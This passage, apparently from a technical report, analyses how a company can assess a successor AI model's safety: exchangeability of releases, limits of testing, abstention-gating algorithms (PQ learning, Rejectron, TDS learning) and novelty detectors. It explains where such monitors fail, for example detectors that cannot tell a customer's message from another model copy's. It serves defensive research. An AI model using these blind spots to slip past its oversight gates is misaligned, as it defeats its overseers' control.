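All of this depends on whether a more capable successor is exchangeable with its predecessors. Engineers have long used evidence from old systems to assess new ones, mostly for hardware. Littlewood, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced*, apply this reasoning to software that replaces an older system and is thought to be better, but they warn that software brings its own challenges. A new pump of a familiar design will probably wear out as the old ones did, but one changed line of code can introduce a flaw that no earlier version had. Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues, in *Conservative Claims for the Probability of Perfection of a Software-based System*, also rely on experience with "previous similar systems", so somebody has to judge which systems are similar.

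The releases can differ in some respects, because the argument uses only their labels. If releases fail independently, the limit still holds when later ones are safer, but the probability can exceed it when later ones are riskier. Suppose the first release has a 0.05% chance of failing, and the chance doubles with each release, reaching 51% for the eleventh. The probability of ten clean releases followed by a failure is then 29%, about three times the limit.

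Increasing capability can cause such a trend, since a model that can do more has more ways to fail. Increasing capability also makes it unclear which releases to count. The company may have made ten releases, four of which added a new tool. If it counts all ten, the limit is 9.1%, and if it counts only those four, the limit is 20%. If it counts only releases that let copies message each other, k is 0 and the limit is 100%, because none of the ten did. The data can't show which count is right. Exchangeability is a reasonable working assumption for a routine update with the same tools, but for a release that adds an ability no earlier model had, assuming exchangeability means assuming most of what the company wants to prove.

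### The claim that alignment is unverifiable

In *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, Gumbau Mezquita (2026) argues that nobody can certify a truly general AI system as safe and be sure that it will stay safe as it modifies itself. Much of the paper builds on Rice's theorem, which states that for any nontrivial question about what a program computes, no algorithm can give the right answer for every program. The theorem doesn't rule out a proof about one particular program. The paper also includes a proposition about finite test sets, which bears on guarantees based on testing.

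All possible inputs are numbered 0, 1, 2 and so on. At stage t, the tester checks inputs 0 through t. In the proposition, each stage has its own program, which answers the tested inputs correctly and every later input wrongly. Every program therefore passes all its tests but is unsafe, even though the test set keeps growing. A tester who sees only the test results can't distinguish this sequence of programs from one in which every program is always right.

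The central point is correct, and it closely resembles the two-model argument, with a fixed list of tests in place of P. A company could release ten successors in a row, each passing a longer test than the last, and all of them could still fail in situations just outside their tests.

The proposition implies less about random testing, because its programs fit a list of tests fixed in advance. A later theorem in the paper extends the result to every finite test plan that accepts correct behavior, but that plan is also fixed in advance. If the company draws its test inputs at random after training ends, nobody can have built the model around them. Suppose 5% of customer inputs lie beyond the point where the program starts to fail. A random sample of 100 customer inputs would then include none of them only 0.6% of the time.

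The paper also counts a program as unsafe if it gives a wrong answer to even one of infinitely many inputs, including one that no customer will ever send. A model can therefore be unsafe in this sense and have a misbehavior rate of zero. Gumbau Mezquita considers a scheme that certifies a system with 99.9% confidence after each modification, and concludes that the scheme still has the same problem. This conclusion is right if deployment includes situations the tests can't produce. But if each round draws fresh tests at random from the deployment distribution, the usual bound on the misbehavior rate holds for each version.

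Even outside P, the proposition shows only that a bad sequence is possible. Another sequence passes the same tests and never fails, and the proposition gives no probability for either. Gumbau Mezquita acknowledges that the point is not that a bad sequence is likely to arise by accident, and that whether a real system ever fails this way is "an empirical question".

So the proposition gives the company no reason to think that its successor is probably like B. To estimate how likely that is, the company needs evidence about how training affects behavior in A. It could look at what happened when earlier models first received a new tool, or let a few copies message each other in a closed trial. Until it has such evidence, the company can have the assistant decline to use the tool, but only because the company already knows which situations belong to A.

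## Declining to act in unfamiliar situations

The company can block a messaging tool it knows is untested, but it can't write a rule for situations nobody has thought of. It needs software that detects those situations and makes the successor abstain by refusing, asking a person or handing over to a fallback.

Allowing the successor to abstain changes the claim from "the successor rarely fails" to "the successor rarely acts and fails". A successor that always abstains would meet this target, so the company also has to limit how often it abstains.

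### Learning from old answers and new questions

Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Perturbations*, proved that a learning program can keep both rates low for any deployment distribution Q, in a framework they call *PQ learning*. The program gets n labeled examples from P and n unlabeled examples from Q. It returns a classifier and the set of situations in which to use it. With probability at least 1 − δ over both samples,

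(share of P where it abstains) + (share of Q where it answers wrongly) ≤ ε.

For the company, the classifier would be a gate that takes a situation and the successor's proposed action, and predicts whether that action would fail. The successor acts only if the gate predicts success. Whether an action fails in a given situation doesn't depend on which model proposed it, so the labeled examples can come from the predecessor's graded record, and the unlabeled ones from actions the successor proposes but doesn't yet carry out. Unlike reweighting the old log, this doesn't require overlap between the two models.

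The simplest case is a rule with two unknown limits. Suppose a bug makes refunds fail when the amount is in a certain range. In the predecessor's record, every refund from $210 to $290 failed, while those of $200 or less and $310 or more went through. The range must start between $200 and $210 and end between $290 and $310. If the gate abstains in those two gaps, it is correct for every other amount, whatever amounts customers request. This includes $250, even if the record has no refund of that amount, because a range that includes $210 and $290 includes everything between them.

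Now suppose no refund in the record failed. The bad range then contains no recorded amount, so it must lie within a single gap between neighboring recorded amounts, which could be any of them. Abstaining in every gap would block most ordinary refunds, so the gate counts the new requests in each gap and abstains only in gaps with more than k. It therefore makes at most k errors on the new requests.

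Without the unlabeled requests, the gate would have to decide what to allow without knowing what it will receive in deployment. If it allowed refunds between $500 and $501, deployment could consist entirely of refunds of $500.50, all of which might fail. Goldwasser and colleagues make the same point about attackers, who can find one mistake and repeat it. Ten thousand requests for $500.50 look suspicious only when the gate can examine them together.

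### The Rejectron algorithm

*Rejectron*, the algorithm in *Beyond Perturbations*, extends this idea to any class of classifiers:

1. Train a classifier h on the labeled examples.
2. Within the class, look for a rival that agrees with h on every labeled example but disagrees with it on as many of the new examples as possible.
3. If the rival disagrees with h on more than a share ε of the new examples, abstain wherever the two disagree and return to step 2 with the remaining examples. Otherwise stop.

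In the refund case, h predicts that every refund will go through. A rival might predict failures between $500 and $600, a range with 400 new requests but no refunds in the record. Nothing in the record shows which is right, so the gate abstains in that range.

An ordinary training program can find the rival if it is given an artificial data set with n + 1 copies of each labeled example, marked with h's answer, and one copy of each of the n new examples, marked with the opposite answer. Disagreeing with h on even one labeled example then adds n + 1 errors, which is more than the rival could avoid by disagreeing with h on every new example.

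The proof assumes that the class contains the true rule, which agrees with h on the labeled examples and is therefore a possible rival. If h were wrong on more than a fraction ε of the new examples still in use, the true rule would disagree with it on those, and the algorithm would not have stopped. As for abstention, every round removes more than a fraction ε of the new examples, so there are at most 1/ε rounds, and a few classifiers describe the whole region where the gate abstains. That region contains none of the n labeled examples, but so simple a region would probably contain at least one if it had much probability under P.

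Up to logarithmic factors, both rates are at most of order √(d/n), where d is the class's VC dimension, the complexity measure used earlier for groups of replies. Ordinary learning, where P equals Q, achieves d/n. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that no PQ learner can do better than √(d/n) in general.

The bounds and sample sizes are large even for refunds, where d is 2. With 3,000 examples of each kind and 95% confidence, the theorem limits abstention under P to 23% and errors under Q to 46%. A related theorem covers one fixed batch of new examples, even if an attacker who knows h chose them all, and lets the company lower one limit by raising the other. To limit errors to 0.1% of the batch and abstention on ordinary requests to 10%, the company would need about 830,000 examples of each kind.

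### Complete novelty can mean complete abstention

The guarantee limits abstention under P because no useful limit under Q is possible in general. The two are related by

abstention under Q ≤ abstention under P + total variation distance.

This is because we can draw a situation from P and change it with probability equal to the distance, so that the result follows Q. The gate abstains on the result only if it would have abstained on the original or the situation changed.

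Suppose the gate abstains in 1% of situations under P. If 5% of conversations start to include photographs, it abstains in at most 6%. If every conversation one day offers the new messaging tool, the distance from P is 1 and the gate may abstain every time. Abstaining is also how the gate handles the two-model argument. If the class contains both a rule under which messages between copies are fine and one under which they all fail, the record is consistent with both, so the gate blocks the messages.

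The formula gives a loose limit when familiar situations merely become more common. After the hospital chain signs up, the distance is 0.45, so the formula allows up to 46% abstention. But no situation has become more than ten times as common, so abstention can be at most ten times the original 1%, or 10%.

Goldwasser and colleagues tested a simplified version of their method on handwritten lowercase letters. Half of each test set was ordinary letters. The other half was capitals in one test and, in the other, thousands of nearly identical copies of letters that a classifier had misread. Their program learned to tell old letters from new ones and abstained on whatever looked new. At suitable thresholds, it rarely made errors and rarely abstained on ordinary letters in both tests. SelectiveNet, an earlier network trained to abstain without seeing the new letters, handled the capitals well,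 with an error rate of 0.8%, but failed on the copies of misread letters.

### Putting a price on abstention

Kalai and Kanade (2021), in *Towards optimally abstaining from prediction with OOD test examples*, charge a fixed price α for each abstention, with an error costing 1. ("OOD" means out of distribution.) Their algorithm considers every rule in the class that fits the labeled examples, and chooses where to abstain so that the total cost on the new examples is as low as possible under the worst of those rules. Solving this requires no knowledge of P or Q. The expected cost per situation is at most

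α × total variation distance + 2d · log₂(3n)/n.

For the refunds, with 3,000 examples of each kind, the second term is 1.75%. If the loss for an abstention is a tenth of the loss for an error and the distance is 0.05, the whole bound is 2.25%. This is much lower than Rejectron's 46%, partly because it is a different kind of guarantee, which includes abstentions under Q in the loss instead of limiting them under P, and holds on average over samples. Kalai and Kanade show that a PAC version would have to allow an extra loss of order α/√n.

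### Accepting or rejecting a whole batch

Both algorithms need a program that finds the best classifier in a class even when the data are badly mislabeled, which can take impossibly long even for quite simple classes. Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan (2023), in *Testable Learning with Distribution Shift*, made the problem easier by letting the learner reject all the new data at once. Their framework, *TDS learning*, has two requirements, each of which must hold with probability at least 1 − δ. If the learner accepts the new data, its classifier must have a low error rate under Q, and if the new data follow the same distribution as the old, the learner must accept them.

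One of their methods describes each situation by a list of numbers and computes every product of up to k of these numbers. The learner rejects if any product's average differs too much between the old and new data. Otherwise it fits a polynomial to the labeled data and uses that as its classifier. This works when every classifier in the class can be closely bounded above and below by polynomials. The method also avoids comparing the two distributions in full, which Klivans and colleagues note takes a number of samples that grows exponentially with the length of the list.

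A learner can meet both requirements and still reject a batch over a tiny, harmless shift, as early learners sometimes did. *Tolerant Algorithms for Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift* (Goel, Shetty and colleagues, 2024) presents learners that accept shifts up to a size proportional to the target error rate. It also gives the first PQ algorithms that stay reasonably fast as the number of features grows, for classes such as flat boundaries when the labeled data follow a bell curve. *Iterative Chow Filtering for Learning with Distribution Shift* (Chandrasekaran, Gkrinias and colleagues, 2026) extends fast PQ learning to more classes, including logical formulas of the form "(A and B) or (C and D)", for data in which all combinations of yes/no features are equally common.

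These fast algorithms allow any Q but only certain kinds of P, so they aren't distribution-free in the sense used for conformal prediction. They also work only for small classes. *Learning Neural Networks with Distribution Shift* (2025) gives the first provably efficient TDS algorithms for neural networks, and its fastest result covers networks with a single hidden layer. A gate for a chat assistant would need a far larger network, and nobody knows what distribution conversations follow.

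The newest result concerns classes in which no classifier is always right. Stavropoulos (2026) shows in *Multiaccuracy as an Error Benchmark for Learning with Distribution Shift* that the standard TDS guarantee is loose even without a shift. If the best classifier in the class is wrong 1% of the time, the guarantee allows errors of about 3%. Under his new criterion, *shift multiaccuracy*, the share of new examples on which the chosen classifier h disagrees with any other classifier c in the class can exceed c's error rate on the old data by only a small margin. A learner can check this criterion without new labels, and it lowers the error bound from about 3% to about 2%.

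Both guarantees still include λ, the term for joint error on old and new data in Ben-David and colleagues' bound. A learner generally can't estimate λ without labels for the new data, so a gate that passes the check may still be wrong if the right answers have changed.

### The same conditions for an AI agent

PQ learning requires a fixed rule for what counts as a failure. If a regulator lowers a recommended dose, the conversations look the same as before, so Rejectron finds no rival worth considering and does not reject the outdated advice. Goldwasser and colleagues state this limit, using the example of a law that changes between training and use. In a long task, even the predecessor's record may be misleading, because whether a step turned out well can depend on which model took the next one.

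The rule must also belong to a class of limited complexity. Suppose the gate uses an embedding model to turn each situation and proposed action into 384 numbers, then draws a flat boundary between successes and failures. The class of such boundaries has a VC dimension of 385. By the batch theorem, limiting errors to 0.1% and abstention under P to 10% would take about 220 million graded examples, 11 times the number of conversations in the predecessor's record. A large neural network would need far more.

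We also have little reason to think a flat boundary separates good actions from bad ones. Goldwasser and colleagues show that if the best rule in the class still misjudges 0.1% of old and new cases, no algorithm can guarantee to keep both rates below about 1.1%. A richer class is more likely to contain the true rule, but it also contains more competing rules, so the gate needs more data or has to abstain more often.

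The unlabeled situations must be available before the successor acts. The company could collect the successor's proposals for a week, use them to set the gate, and then apply the gate to later conversations. That works while Q stays the same, but once the successor starts acting, customers respond to what it does and Q changes.

*Adversarial Resilience in Sequential Prediction via Abstention* (2023) introduced a model in which situations arrive one at a time. Some come from a fixed distribution, but an adversary can insert any number of others, and abstaining on those carries no penalty. The learner sees the right answer after every round. Blanchard, Edelman and colleagues (2026), in *Tight Mistake—Abstention Tradeoffs for Sequential Prediction under Adversarial Injections*, prove that when the fixed distribution is unknown and the adversary doesn't react to the learner, mistakes and needless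 abstentions can both stay around √(dT) over T rounds. For the gate with d = 385 and 10 million conversations, that is about 62,000 of each, up to a constant factor. Their results extend to cases where the learner never finds out the answer after abstaining, which suits a gate that blocks actions. But the gate still learns that it wrongly allowed an action only after the successor has taken it, which is too late if the action erases a customer's database.

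### Stopping halfway

All of this assumes that abstaining is safe, or at least does little harm. Kalai and Kanade write that abstaining may be worthwhile if it does substantially less harm than an error. The assumption is plausible for medical scans, where a doctor can look at whatever the program declines to classify, but less plausible for an agent in the middle of a task.

Suppose the successor is moving a customer's orders from an old database to a new one in 20 steps. A botched move would cost the customer $10,000. Declining the job at the start would cost $100 in delay. Stopping at step 10 would cost $4,000, because the orders would be split between two databases and neither would work properly.

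In Kalai and Kanade's terms, α has risen from 0.01 to 0.4. If the distance between old and new situations is 0.05, the loss due to unfamiliarity in their bound rises from 0.05% to 2% of the loss from an error. The theorem also assumes that α is fixed, whereas here it depends on how far the agent has got.

The right decision also changes partway through the task. The successor should decline to start if the chance of a botched move is above 1%, but at step ten it should stop only if that chance is above 40%. In an unfamiliar situation nobody knows the chance, which is why the company wanted the successor to abstain. If stopping does as much harm as failing, as it might for an agent that controls a patient's breathing machine, abstaining gives no protection.

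Long tasks also make needless interruptions more common. A gate that abstains on 1% of familiar steps, independently at each step, interrupts 18% of familiar 20-step tasks.

The company can design the system so that stopping is less disruptive. The successor could keep the old database running until the new one passes its checks, so that stopping at any step leaves the customer where they started. The gate could also check the whole plan before the first step, although the tools' outputs won't be known yet. These measures need testing too, because running an undo function on a half-moved database for the first time is itself an unfamiliar situation.

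Each fallback has a weakness. The predecessor has a long record, but it has never dealt with messages between copies either. Staff can use judgment, but unfamiliar situations tend to affect many customers at once. If an update puts something unfamiliar in every conversation, all 27,000 of a day's conversations could go to people who normally handle a few hundred. Abstention can also affect some groups more than others, as Goldwasser and colleagues warn. If few of the labeled examples are in Welsh, Welsh speakers may get refusals for requests the successor would have handled well.

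### Why novelty detectors can miss what is new

In practice, a company is more likely to use a *novelty detector*, a program that scores how much a situation differs from past data and abstains when the score exceeds a threshold. Many detectors measure distances between the lists of numbers that a neural network computes from its inputs.

A detector can only use the information in its representation. Suppose the embedding model receives the text of a message but not the name of the sender. "Please reset this account" then produces the same 384 numbers whether it comes from a customer or from another copy of the assistant. A detector that uses only those numbers must either allow both messages or block both, and collecting more data doesn't help.

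Even with a complete representation, a detector can miss new points if it is too simple. *Efficient Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift* (Kalai and Kanade, 2021) gives an example with four points on a circle. The old data consist of two opposite points, and the new data add another opposite pair. Every classifier in the class is a straight line through the center. The labels of the old pair give no information about the labels of the new pair, so the program should abstain on the new points. But a detector limited to the same lines can't separate the old pair from the new one, because each line puts opposite points on opposite sides. The paper's algorithm first splits the points by predicted label, then looks for new points within each half. Blind spots in a large network may not all have such a simple fix.

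Novelty is also different from danger, so a novelty detector may stop a harmless request written in an unusual dialect and let through a familiar-looking request that the successor gets wrong.

Heng and Soh (2025), in *Know When to Abstain*, address this last problem by scoring a situation on how its distance to past cases the model got right compares with its distance to cases it got wrong. They prove that two such scores are optimal under certain conditions, for example if the network's numbers follow bell curves, but don't claim that these conditions hold in practice. Their methods still did consistently better than existing ones in tests on shifted image and text inputs.

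This is a good reason to use detectors even without a guarantee. If the fallback is safe, a detector can't add failures, because it only stops actions. The company can also bound the rate of needless stops in familiar situations. If the detector stops 30 of 3,000 familiar conversations, the Clopper-Pearson upper limit on that rate is 1.35%. Only the detector's benefit in unfamiliar situations remains unknown.

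The company can make unfamiliar situations easier to detect by recording more about each situation. The Future of Life Institute's *Safe Behavior in Open Worlds*, a summary of a research project, recommends that AI systems track as many variables as possible to notice anomalies. For the assistant, these could include who sent each message, which tools are available and what types of file are attached. A simple rule could then stop the successor whenever one of these fields has a value that never occurred in testing. This rule would have caught the photographs, the web-search tool and the messages between copies, even if nobody had anticipated them. It would miss another copy's message if a customer pasted it into the chat, because every field would have a familiar value.
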